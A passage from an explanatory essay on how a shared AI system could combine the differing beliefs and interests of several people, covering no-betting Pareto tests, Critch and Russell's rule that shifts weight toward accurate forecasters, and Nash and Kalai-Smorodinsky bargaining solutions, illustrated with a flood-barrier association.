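Brunnermeier and colleagues offer a reply that libertarians might accept, since libertarians allow limits on choices that harm others. Ana and Ben each expect to gain 0.6 points from the barrier and expect the other to lose 2.6, so each is agreeing to something they think will hurt the other far more than it helps them. One of the three economists disagreed with calling this an "externality", the usual term for a harm that one person's choice imposes on others. A defender can also answer that Ben consented, which normally settles the matter.

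Consent matters less when people are spending someone else's money. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is especially strong for institutions such as pension funds, which can't excuse a poor return by saying they chose to hold optimistic beliefs on their clients' behalf. An association that spends its members' levy is in a similar position.

The belief-neutral criterion can override people even when nobody harms anyone else. Suppose every household agrees that one home in ten will flood, but each believes its own is safe. Under the criterion, only beliefs that fit the agreed rate count, so it can support compulsory insurance, much as it can support seat-belt laws. Someone who accepts the argument about harm to others could still object to overriding people in these cases.

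Even a firm defender of ex ante agreement has a reason to reject Ana and Ben's barrier. The two could make a bet instead, with Ben paying Ana 2 points if a flood comes and Ana paying Ben 2 if it doesn't. Each would then be one point better off than with the barrier, whether or not a flood comes. Respect for ex ante agreement matters more for plans that give extra weight to members whose predictions come true, since members accept those plans precisely because their beliefs differ.

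### A test for shared belief

A system can look for spurious unanimity by asking whether there is any shared belief under which everyone gains:

1. List the events that matter, and ask each affected member how much they would gain or lose in each event compared with the fallback.
2. Search for a set of probabilities under which every affected member would expect to gain.
3. If there is one, report it. If there is none, report the weights under which the plan brings no improvement in any event.

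With two events, the system only has to compare the members' thresholds, such as Ana's 75 percent and Ben's 25 percent. With more than two, it can solve a small optimisation problem to maximise the lowest expected gain. For the barrier, the best available probability is 50 percent, at which Ana and Ben each expect to lose a point.

Members don't have to reveal their probabilities for the test, so they have no reason to misstate them. The test checks each person's gain separately, so it doesn't assume that a point means as much to one member as to another. It does require members to report their utilities honestly. Gilboa and colleagues imagine regulators asking companies to present a shared belief that would justify a large financial deal. They admit that executives computing integrals before a judge might seem outlandish, but the calculation is routine for an AI system.

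The test's result depends on which events are listed. Suppose the contractor adds the possibility that the government will refund the whole cost and pay a bonus, leaving Ana and Ben with 5 points each. The barrier now passes the test, because both would gain if they believed the refund had more than a one-in-six chance and the other two events were equally likely. It passes even if both think a refund is impossible. Limiting the search to averages of the members' own beliefs would prevent this. Gilboa and colleagues chose not to impose that limit, because if some members must be wrong, all of them might be. A reasonable compromise is for the system to show members the belief that makes the plan pass and let them or an outside expert judge whether it is credible.

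If an option fails the test, the system should start a conversation rather than automatically veto it. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the criterion may be too narrow for people who do not reason with exact probabilities. The system could first ask Ana and Ben to compare their evidence about the river. If they still disagree, it should tell them that no payment between them can offset this design's loss, which is 2 points in total either way. The contractor would have to change the barrier itself, perhaps by extending it past Ben's house.

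## Plans that give more weight to members whose predictions come true

Ana and Ben's barrier was a single decision. A system that acts for a group over many years can also let later decisions depend on what happens in the meantime, and members who disagree about the future may find such plans attractive. One example is Ada and Ben's conditional wall, which would go up only if the river passed a certain mark. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) found that if such a plan is Pareto-optimal ex ante (by each member's own beliefs before the system starts), the system must give more weight over time to the aims of the members who best predict its observations.

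### Betting on a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. It can give the whole cake to one of them or half to each. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. But Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both therefore prefer this plan, which is a bet on the colour.

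A robot can't carry out this plan if it looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30*r*, giving Bob the whole cake is worth 30(1 − *r*), and giving each of them half is worth 20.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
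| Exactly 1/3 | Halves the cake or gives Bob everything | 20 at most | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Halves the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Halves the cake or gives Alice everything | 20 to 30 | 20 at most |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

No fixed weight gives both of them 27. At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two ways of dividing the cake score equally and the robot could choose between them based on the cake's colour, but one person still expects no more than 20.

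The plan becomes possible if the weights can change. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 1.5, so the robot gives it to Alice.

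A milder disagreement would not have this effect. If Alice had given red a 60 percent chance and Bob 40 percent, a red cake would move the weights to only 1.5 to 1. The robot gives one person everything only when the ratio is above 2 to 1, so it would halve the cake. Both would prefer this, because the bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each.

### The general rule

Critch and Russell's theorem covers any number of members and any fixed number of steps. At each step the system makes an observation and then acts. The members agree on what the system can observe and do, but they may disagree about everything else, including how the world works. According to the theorem, a plan is Pareto-optimal ex ante exactly when there are initial weights for which the system, at every step, chooses the action *x* that maximises

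*w*₁*P*₁(*h*)*E*₁(*x*, *h*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*h*)*E*₂(*x*, *h*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*h*)*E*ₙ(*x*, *h*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *h* is the history so far, meaning everything the system has observed and done.
- *w*₁ is the first member's initial weight. The weights are zero or more and add up to one.
- *P*₁(*h*) is the probability the first member gave, at the start, to the observations in *h*, supposing that the system took the actions in *h*. Members therefore get no credit for guessing what the system itself would do.
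- *E*₁(*x*, *h*) is the utility the first member would expect if the system now did *x* and then followed the rest of the plan. It uses the first member's own beliefs, updated on the history.

The products *w*₁*P*₁(*h*), *w*₂*P*₂(*h*) and so on are the members' current weights, and only the ratios between them matter. If all members have the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation, so the ratios never change. The rule then reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

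For the conditional wall, suppose Ada puts the chance that the river will pass the mark within five years at 60 percent, Ben puts it at 20 percent, and they start with equal weights. If the river passes the mark, the ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's becomes 0.6 to 0.2, or 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio becomes 0.4 to 0.8, or 1 to 2.

Suppose the river does pass the mark, but building costs have risen. Ada now expects to gain 5 points from raising the wall, and Ben expects to lose 10. With equal weights, the system would leave the wall alone, but Ada's weight is now three times Ben's, so her gain counts for 15 against his loss of 10 and the system raises the wall. Ben accepted this risk at the start because he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the weights would move in his favour. Ada and Ben each expected their own share of the total weight to rise from 50 to about 58 percent.

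The weights can also shift gradually. Suppose the system reads a river gauge every week. Each week, Ada thinks the river has a 60 percent chance of rising and Ben thinks it has a 40 percent chance, whatever happened in earlier weeks. Each rise multiplies the ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each fall divides the ratio by 1.5. If they start with equal weights, then after six rises and four falls, in any order, the ratio is 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, so Ada has about 69 percent of the weight.

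Over longer periods, even this modest disagreement has large effects. If the gauge really rises in 60 percent of weeks, it will typically rise about ten more times than it falls over 50 weeks, and Ada's weight will then be about 58 times Ben's. Luck can also produce a gap this large. If rises and falls are equally likely, Ada and Ben are equally wrong, but after 100 weeks there is still a 37 percent chance that one of them has at least 58 times the other's weight.

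A plan that serves only Alice and gives Bob a weight of zero also passes the test, so the theorem does not determine the initial weights. Members have to settle those by bargaining.

### Why the rule holds

The proof needs only basic mathematics. With two members, it runs as follows:

1. Every plan gives a pair of numbers, the utility Alice expects by her beliefs and the utility Bob expects by his. We can plot each pair as a point. The system can also toss a coin at the start to choose between two plans, so every point on the line between two achievable points is achievable too. The set of achievable points is therefore *convex*, which means that it has no dents. A plan is Pareto-optimal when its point lies on the upper-right edge. Through any point on that edge we can draw a straight line with the whole set on one side, and the slope of the line gives a pair of weights. The plan maximises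 the sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities with those weights.
2. Now imagine a single decision-maker facing a hidden coin. With probability *w*₁ the coin lands on Alice's side, in which case the world works as Alice believes and the goal is to maximise her utility. With probability *w*₂ it lands on Bob's side, and both the world and the goal are Bob's. For any plan, this decision-maker's expected utility is exactly the weighted sum from the first step. So the Pareto-optimal plans are the plans that would be best for this imaginary decision-maker.
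3. A single decision-maker can find the best plan by working backwards. It finds the best last action for every possible history, then the best second-to-last action given what it will do afterwards, and so on. At each point, it uses its observations to update its belief about the hidden coin. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of Alice's side is proportional to *w*₁*P*₁(*h*), and that of Bob's side is proportional to *w*₂*P*₂(*h*). These are the weights in the formula.

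If some weights are zero, the "exactly when" in the theorem holds only for a weaker definition of Pareto-optimality, which requires that no alternative be better for every member. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, uses this definition.

### How it avoids the impossibility result

Hylland, Zeckhauser and Mongin found that a group can't follow every unanimous preference of its members and still give weight to members with different beliefs. Critch and Russell's rule appears to do both. The impossibility result doesn't apply to their rule because it assumes the group has a single utility function that assigns each outcome the same value in every state of the world, and the combined objective in Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't have this property.

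In the cake example with equal initial weights, giving Alice the whole cake adds 13.5 to the robot's objective if the cake is red but only 1.5 if it is green. The group's utility therefore depends on the colour, even though no member's utility does. The hidden coin in the proof has the same role, because it determines both how the world works and whose utility counts.

Because the rule uses each member's own beliefs, it would also accept the bet on Ana's garden that caused the contradiction in the earlier proof.

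The drawback is that the group no longer has a definite belief. The cake robot would make the same choices whether we describe it as thinking that red and green are equally likely and caring more about Alice when the cake is red, or as thinking that red has an 80 percent chance, with its utilities rescaled to match. So a system that follows the rule can plan for a flood without having an estimate to give a resident who asks how likely a flood is. If the group wants an estimate, the system has to pool the members' probabilities separately.

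The rule also allows bets that the no-betting criterion rules out. Alice does better with the bet than with half a cake only if the chance of red is above two in three, and Bob does better only if it is below one in three, so no single probability makes the bet better for both. The rule's allowing a bet doesn't show that the bet makes people better off. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion that can favour restricting such bets.

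### Precedents in economics

Economists had studied similar plans for *syndicates*, groups that share the proceeds of a risky venture. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) derived a Pareto-optimal plan for paying out a syndicate's money over time. In the special case he solved, the syndicate acts like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members according to explicit formulas.

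Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, asked more generally when a group behaves like an individual in this way. His main result concerned linear contracts, which pay each member a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected it by showing that when beliefs differ, linear contracts are sufficient but not always necessary for a group to behave like an individual. Such contracts are necessary if the group is to behave this way whatever its members believe.

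The closest precedent for shifting weights is a model of markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, consider traders who disagree about the chances of some event that recurs at every date, and who divide the available goods between them. In any Pareto-optimal division, the following product is the same for every trader at each date:

initial weight × discount for time × probability the trader gave to events so far × value to the trader of one more unit.

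The first factors are the same as the current weights in Critch and Russell's formula, except for the discount, which reflects how patient a trader is. A trader who predicted events well has a higher weight, so the products are equal only if one more unit is worth less to that trader, which means that good forecasters consume more.

If the traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, their shares of the market's wealth follow Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose two such traders start with equal wealth, and one puts the chance of a rise at 60 percent while the other puts it at 40 percent. After six rises and four falls, the first would have 2.25 times as much wealth as the second, the same ratio as Ada's and Ben's weights. The market updates like a single person who starts out unsure which trader is right.

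*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in a Pareto-optimal division, only beliefs and patience determine whether a trader survives in the long run. If traders are equally patient and one has beliefs closer to the truth than everyone else's, the others' consumption shrinks towards zero. But greater patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose the true chance of a rise is 60 percent. A trader who thinks it is 40 percent but values the next period's consumption at 98 percent of this period's will eventually outlast a trader who has the right figure but values the next period's consumption at 90 percent. These results may fail when traders cannot bet on every event.

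Even if it began with equal weights, a shared AI system that ran for long enough could likewise end up serving almost nobody except its best forecaster. This happens only if the members keep making different predictions. If Ada and Ben both learn from the gauge and their forecasts converge, later readings barely change the weights, which settle at the ratio they have reached.

How much a member loses after a wrong prediction also depends on the shape of people's utilities. In Blume and Easley's model, people value their last bit of consumption so highly that nobody's share falls to zero at any particular date. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility and the robot could cut the cake anywhere, Alice would get 90 percent of a red cake and Bob would get 10 percent. With the utilities in the original example, Bob gets nothing after one wrong prediction.

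### Experiments on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple system that follows the rule. It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake, and its two members want it to reach different goals. The first member believes that every move succeeds. The second believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the system to a neighbouring square it didn't choose.

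In one run, moves always succeeded. The system first headed for the second member's goal, but each success multiplied the first member's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the system turned towards the first member's goal.

In another run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first member had given this event a probability of zero, so that member's weight fell to zero and the system went straight to the second member's goal. Under the rule, no later event could have restored the weight. Few people who say they are certain would stake all their future influence on it, so a system for real groups should warn members who enter a probability of 0 or 100 percent, or reject such figures.

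Desai and colleagues also examined how the plan looked to the losing member during a run. From each position, they simulated the rest of the run 100 times, assuming that the loser's beliefs were correct. When moves always succeeded, the second member remained optimistic until the system turned, and then that member's expected reward fell sharply. When the first move failed, the first member knew immediately that it had lost. Desai and colleagues note that members in this situation may be tempted to stop cooperating.

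The experiments confirm little more than that the system behaves as the theorem predicts. In the published peer reviews of the 2018 paper, reviewers pointed out that the grid is tiny and that the system can see exactly where it is, although the theory also covers systems with limited information. One reviewer added that the work is not really reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards during trials, because the system starts with both members' models of the world and plans from them.

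Apart from the mention in Critch and Krueger's research agenda, the theorem seems to have been little used since, and it does not appear to have been tested with real groups yet.

### What the theorem assumes

Critch and Russell assume that the members know one another's beliefs, know that everyone knows them, and no longer want to change their own in response. In practice, someone who disagrees with you may have seen something you haven't. In Aumann's coin example, a system that treated the two people's first estimates as final would set up a bet between them, even though they would have no reason to bet once they had told each other what they saw.

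A system should therefore help members exchange evidence before it applies the rule. Members with useful information may want something in return, and Critch suggests that Alice could give up some of her initial weight in exchange for what Bob knows. He leaves finding a good procedure for such trades to future work.

Members must also be able to state their beliefs in great detail. If the system will read the river gauge once a year for ten years and record only whether the water passed the mark, there are 1,024 possible records, and the rule needs each member's probability for whichever one occurs. The system could ask Ada only for the chance that the water passes the mark in a given year, then calculate the probability of each record. But if it assumes that she would never revise that figure, it will penalise her for mistakes she would have corrected after two or three readings. Reviewers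 of the 2018 paper also doubted whether people could state their beliefs so precisely, or would want to.

The members also have to choose the whole plan at the start, and the system must stick to it. If the cake robot saw a red cake and then recalculated the best division with equal weights for both people, it would halve the cake, and Alice would lose her winnings. Critch and Russell suggest that making the bets explicit could help people negotiate more attractive contracts, as long as the parties are still willing to honour them once they know who has won.

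Finally, the theorem assumes that members have no influence once the system is running. A resident with a key to the sluice gates might be able to keep the river below the mark, and so gain the weight given for a correct prediction. Critch and Russell describe accounting for members who keep some active control as a separate technical challenge.

Safety can require that kind of control. The simplest version that Critch and Krueger discuss is a system that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. In some cases, any one stakeholder could have the authority to shut the system down. They warn that a system becomes useless if stakeholders stop it too often. Under a plan with shifting weights, the member whose prediction has just failed has the most reason to stop it.

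### Should good forecasters get their way?

Suppose Carla predicts the river less accurately than Ada does. After a few years, the system gives less weight to keeping Carla's rent down, although a rent increase hurts her as much as before. Her mistakes about the river are a good reason to rely less on her forecasts, but not to give her interests less weight. The rule may also favour people with more education or free time if they make better forecasts.

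Critch replies that the members chose this. Each expected, by their own beliefs, to do at least as well under the plan as under any alternative that treated the others no worse. Refusing to let the weights shift would mean turning down improvements that everyone wanted. Carla, for example, accepted the risk of losing some influence because she expected to gain some.

This reply is fairly convincing when adults who understand the plan are betting something they could lose without serious harm. It is weaker when a member's beliefs come from a misleading article, or when a spokesperson has bet other people's influence without asking them. It doesn't apply to tenants who move in after the plan starts. People may also reject the premise that a plan has to be Pareto-optimal. One reviewer of the 2018 paper argued that people often prefer a fairer plan to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them.

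The shifting weights are also not evidence about whose aims are right. The hidden coin in the proof links how the world works to the goal the system ought to pursue, but Critch calls the coin a fiction. He adds that many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world, and that someone whose priorities shifted as these weights do might feel they had done so.

A group can instead use track records to weight only the members' forecasts, and keep the weights on their utilities fixed. The members expect to get less from this plan. If Alice and Bob pool their beliefs equally, the robot puts the chance of red at 50 percent and halves the cake, so each of them gets 20 points instead of the 27 they expect from the bet. But if a point means as much to Alice as to Bob, halving the cake gives them 40 points in total, compared with 30 from the bet, whatever the colour.

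The association could also allow bets on only some matters. For example, Ada and Ben might agree that whoever predicts the river more accurately gets more say over the height of the wall or the route of the path, while the plan guarantees compensation for the households on the bend regardless of anyone's predictions.

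## Bargaining over a joint decision

Members have to agree on their starting weights in a long-run plan and on who pays for the barrier. Unlike a vote, where the losers must accept the result, *bargaining* lets any party refuse, so a deal has to give each party at least what it would get without one.

After the hydrologist's survey, for example, Ada and Ben would outvote Carla two to one. But suppose the association can build only if all three residents sign. Compared with no barrier, building it would give each owner 5 more points and Carla 27.5 fewer. Even if the owners could transfer points to Carla one for one, they could offer only 10, so she would refuse. A deal becomes possible if her landlord agrees not to raise the rent, because she would then have a dry home at no extra cost.

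### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two rational people should each expect to gain from a deal. He assumed that they know each other's preferences and that neither can affect the other without the other's consent. They can also agree to toss a coin between two deals. He proposed conditions that a solution should meet:

- *Pareto*: the parties never choose a deal if another is better for both.
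- *Symmetry*: if the possible gains look the same from both sides, the parties gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- *Independence*: if the parties would choose a deal from a large set of options, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- *Scale invariance*: the units of utility make no difference. Nash built this into his definition of utility instead of listing it separately.

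Only one rule meets all four. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities from a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point, the parties choose the deal that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The proof is short:

1. Take the deal with the highest product and change the units so that each party gains exactly 1 from it.
2. No available deal now has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a coin weighted slightly towards it would raise the product above 1.
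3. Imagine a larger, symmetrical set that contains all the available deals and in which gains still add up to no more than 2. By the Pareto and symmetry conditions, the parties would choose gains of 1 and 1 from this set.
4. That deal is also in the original set, so by independence they choose it there too.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. The product of their gains is highest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. A rule that maximised the sum of their gains would leave the ball with Bill, who values it at 2 points to Jack's 1. Bill would then gain 14 points and Jack 4, which raises the sum from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56.

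Choosing the deal with the highest total utility requires knowing whether a point means as much to Bill as to Jack, but the product rule doesn't need that comparison. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best deal stays the same. Nash's solution also implies starting weights for a long-run plan, because it maximises a weighted sum in which each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. Bill's and Jack's weights would be in the ratio 5 to 12.

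### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The independence condition has attracted the most criticism. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with *monotonicity*, which requires that a party not end up worse off if its options improve for every payoff the other party might get. They proved that the resulting four axioms lead to a different solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept.

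Suppose the association bargains with the households on the bend, who can block the planning permit. If the association gains *x* points, the households can gain up to *y* = 50 − *x*/2, and without a deal both sides gain nothing. Nash's product, *x*(50 − *x*/2), is highest when *x* is 50 and *y* is 25. The association could gain at most 100 points and the households at most 50. Giving each side half of its maximum also leads to 50 and 25, so both solutions give the same result.

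Now suppose a planning rule prevents the households from gaining more than 25.

| | Most each side could gain | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 and 50 | 50 and 25 | 50 and 25 |
| Households capped at 25 | 100 and 25 | 50 and 25 | 66.7 and 16.7 |

Nash's solution stays the same because the rule only removes deals that the parties would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution changes because the most the households can get has halved. Each side now gets two thirds of its maximum.

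An example shows the appeal of monotonicity. Suppose the best available deals give two parties 0 and 100 points, 75 and 75, or 100 and 0, or mixtures of these. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution both choose 75 and 75. A new building method then lets the parties get 100 and 70. By mixing this deal with the one that gives them 0 and 100, the second party could get 77.5 points while the first still gets 75. But Nash's solution moves to 100 and 70, so the second party loses 5 points even though the available deals have improved. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution raises both parties to about 77.

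Nash's solution has an advantage when an AI system drafts the options. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the system can raise one side's share by adding proposals that are very generous to that side, even if nobody would choose them. Under Nash's, an added proposal changes the outcome only if it, or a mixture that includes it, gives a higher product of the two sides' gains than the current choice.

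### What happens without an agreement

Suppose two sides have 100 points to divide. If neither gets anything without a deal, both solutions give them 50 each. If the first side would get 20 without a deal and the second nothing, a deal adds only 80 points. Each side gets 40 of these, so the first ends up with 60 and the second with 40.

The first side gains 10 points from a fallback that it never uses, so it would be willing to give up almost 10 points to prepare one, for example by commissioning plans for a private wall. It would also gain 10 points by reducing the other side's fallback by 20, which gives each side a reason to make threats. Nash's 1950 model leaves threats out because neither party can affect the other without consent, but his "Two-Person Cooperative Games" (1953) covers them. On a river, one party can often harm another without consent. For example, the association could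 pile up sandbags on its own land and send water towards the bend.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the parties don't reach an agreement. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla can transfer points one for one. If the fallback is no barrier, Carla refuses to sign and keeps her 87.5 points. If the fallback is a majority vote, the barrier is built, which gives Ada and Ben 80 points each and Carla 60. Cancelling it would raise their combined total by 17.5 points, and Nash's solution divides this gain equally. Carla then transfers about 10.8 points each to Ada and Ben in return for not building, and ends up with about 66. The association doesn't build the barrier in either case, but Carla ends up with over 20 points fewer when the fallback is a majority vote.

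Many philosophers therefore doubt that bargaining solutions are fair. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to people's ability to threaten one another is not a conception of justice. A group can reduce this problem by first agreeing on a fair fallback, such as one in which nobody may push water onto a neighbour's land. Bargaining then divides only the gains beyond that fallback, but bargaining solutions don't specify how to choose it.

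### When both sides expect to win

So far, the parties have agreed about what would happen without a deal. Suppose instead that the association and the owner of the riverbank are dividing 100 points and will go to court if talks fail. Legal costs would use up 20 points, and the winner would get the other 80. Each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, so each expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 points from going to court. Together they expect 112 points, so no fixed split of the 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from court.

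If the association and the landowner agreed on the probability that the association would win in court, they could reach a deal. Whatever that probability, their expected shares from going to court would add up to 80, leaving 20 points to divide. If both put it at 70 percent, for instance, their expected shares would be 56 and 24. Nash's solution would add 10 points to each, giving the association 66 and the landowner 34.

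*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes the same problem between states. Two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. If each is certain it will win, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no split satisfies both. The war wastes $40, while the lawsuit wastes 20 points, so it takes more optimism to prevent a deal. Two states that each gave themselves a 70 percent chance would still accept an even split, because each would expect exactly $50 from fighting.

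Fearon did not think that optimism alone could explain war between rational states. He shared Harsanyi's view of priors, so he held that rational states that disagree about who would win must have different information, and that both could gain by sharing it. He argued that they may not share it because each can benefit from exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. He also showed that states may fight because they can't trust each other to keep a deal that both prefer to war. If priors can differ, the talks between the association and the landowner could have failed even if neither side had private information.

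Fearon's bargaining range also depends on the parties being able to divide what is at stake. A barrier can't be divided, because it either exists or doesn't, but Fearon points out that parties can usually reach intermediate deals by making payments, linking the decision to other issues, using lotteries or taking turns. He notes that Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

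Experiments suggest that taking a side is enough to make people overoptimistic. In "Explaining Bargaining Impasse" (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed experiments in which pairs of people negotiated a settlement to a lawsuit after reading the same case file. When people learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. In another experiment, asking people to list weaknesses in their own case reduced failures from 35 to 4 percent. A mediating system could easily ask for such a list. The two sides could still disagree about the lawsuit, because an even split becomes acceptable once each side's estimate of its own chances falls from 70 to 62 percent.

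### When optimism does not cause delay

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that lasting optimism can make people settle at once. Suppose two people are dividing £100, and each round of delay destroys 40 percent of what is left. In each round, one person makes an offer, which the other can accept or reject. Each is certain that they will make all the later offers themselves, and each knows what the other believes.

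With only two rounds, they don't settle in the first. Whoever makes the last offer can take everything, so each expects to get £60 by waiting, and there isn't enough money to give them both that much. With four rounds, they can reason backwards:

1. In round four, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
2. In round three, both expect to take everything in round four, so they don't settle.
3. In round two, both know that rejecting an offer means waiting until round four, when only 36 percent of the current sum will remain. The person making the offer therefore gives the other 36 percent and keeps 64.
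4. In round one, both expect to get that 64 percent in round two, when £60 will be left. This is worth £38.40 to each of them. They need less than £77 to satisfy both, so they settle immediately.

A person who stays optimistic will bargain harder later, so the other person has less to gain by waiting. Yildiz proved that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, two people settle immediately if it is common knowledge that they will remain optimistic for long enough.

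The result doesn't apply to the lawsuit because it covers optimism about a person's share of a future agreement, which needs the other person's consent. Either side can go to court without the other's consent, so each still expects 56 points there even if the other is stubborn. Yildiz gives an example in which two people never settle, however long the talks can last, because each believes that walking away will bring them more than half of the total.

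The theorem also assumes that people do not expect to change each other's minds. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) showed that optimists may delay agreement if each expects events to prove them right and persuade the other to concede. If the flood season starts next month, for example, Ada and Ben may each prefer to postpone the negotiations. Ali (2006) found that when more than two parties must all agree, extreme optimism can cause delay even in long negotiations, and that majority rule may then waste less than unanimity.

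Evidence from real disputes is mixed. Some labour disputes go to an ordinary arbitrator, who can impose any settlement, and others go to a final-offer arbitrator, who must pick one side's proposal. Yildiz (2010) notes in a review that more cases settle before arbitration under the final-offer system. In a 1989 study, Henry Farber and Max Bazerman concluded that optimism could not explain the difference.

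### Deals that depend on a test

If the parties are still too optimistic to agree on a fixed split, they can agree on one that depends on a future event. Suppose an engineer can run a test at almost no cost, and the association and the landowner each see a 70% chance that the test will support them, the same chance they give themselves in court. They agree to give 85 points to the side the test supports and 15 to the other. Each expects 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 15 = 64 points, more than the 56 it expects from court.

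This deal resembles the bets in long-run plans, but it doesn't need opposed beliefs to be better than the lawsuit for both sides. Whoever wins the test gets 85 points instead of the 80 from winning in court, and the loser gets 15 instead of nothing. Both sides would therefore prefer the deal under any shared belief, as long as each had the same chance of winning the test as of winning in court. The deal passes the no-betting criterion when the lawsuit is the fallback.

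The stakes can also be smaller. If the winner gets 70 points and the loser gets 30, each side expects 58, which is still better than court. At 65 and 35, each side expects 56, the same as from court, so a more even split would be worse than court for both. A system could limit what the loser gives up by starting with the most even split that both sides prefer to the lawsuit.

Finding a suitable test may be harder than designing the payments. If each side thought the test had only an even chance of going its way, it would value the 85 and 15 deal at 50 points and would rather go to court. As with long-run bets, the parties must also commit before they see the result, and neither should be able to influence it.

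### Parties that split or merge

When more than two parties bargain, Nash's rule maximizes the product of all their gains. Two equal parties who divide 100 points get 50 each. If one of them splits into two parties, and each can refuse a deal, all three get a third. The side that split raises its total share from 1/2 to 2/3, although it has no more people and contributes nothing new. Conversely, if two of three equal parties merge, their combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This is Harsanyi's *joint-bargaining paradox*, in which joining forces can make bargainers worse off. The association might therefore get a worse deal from the city by bargaining as one body than its members would get by bargaining separately.

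Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation of why merging can hurt a group in bargaining. In their account, the members trade several rights to make proposals for a single one, which benefits everyone outside the group. Vidal-Puga designed a procedure that gives larger groups more chances to propose. He applied it to a three-party economy in which a lack of shared information limits what two of the parties can achieve together. Under an established rule, each of these two gets 1.135 points alone and 1.125 if they merge. Under Vidal-Puga's procedure, each gets 1.167 if they merge.

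The new rule creates a different problem, because it rewards parties for adding members who contribute nothing. Suppose two parties share one unit that they can create only together, so each gets a half. If the second party recruits a useless ally, Vidal-Puga's formula gives that party 7/12 and the ally 1/12, so their side gets two thirds. False identities would therefore be as valuable in this kind of bargaining as in voting.

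A system can avoid both problems by weighting the underlying interests instead of counting the parties. In the weighted version of Nash's rule, each party's gain is raised to the power of its weight before the gains are multiplied. Suppose two sides have weights of 1/2 each, and one splits into two parties with weights of 1/4 each. The three parties then get 50, 25 and 25 points, so the side that split still gets 50 in total and gains nothing by splitting. But someone has to set the weights, which reopens the dispute over whether a group's influence should grow with its size or with the square root of its size.

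Parties may also leave in groups. Ray and Vohra (2025) point out that Nash's solution extends easily to any number of parties, but that there is still no widely applicable account of how to divide gains when smaller groups have alternatives of their own. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla could make 120 points together and nothing alone. Nash's rule gives them 40 each. But if Ada and Ben could make 100 points without Carla, they would do better to leave and take 50 each. If every pair could make 100 points, no division of the 120 would keep every pair from leaving, because giving each pair at least 100 would take 150 points in total.

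### When someone joins or leaves

Two conditions describe how a solution should respond when the list of parties changes, and they support different solutions.

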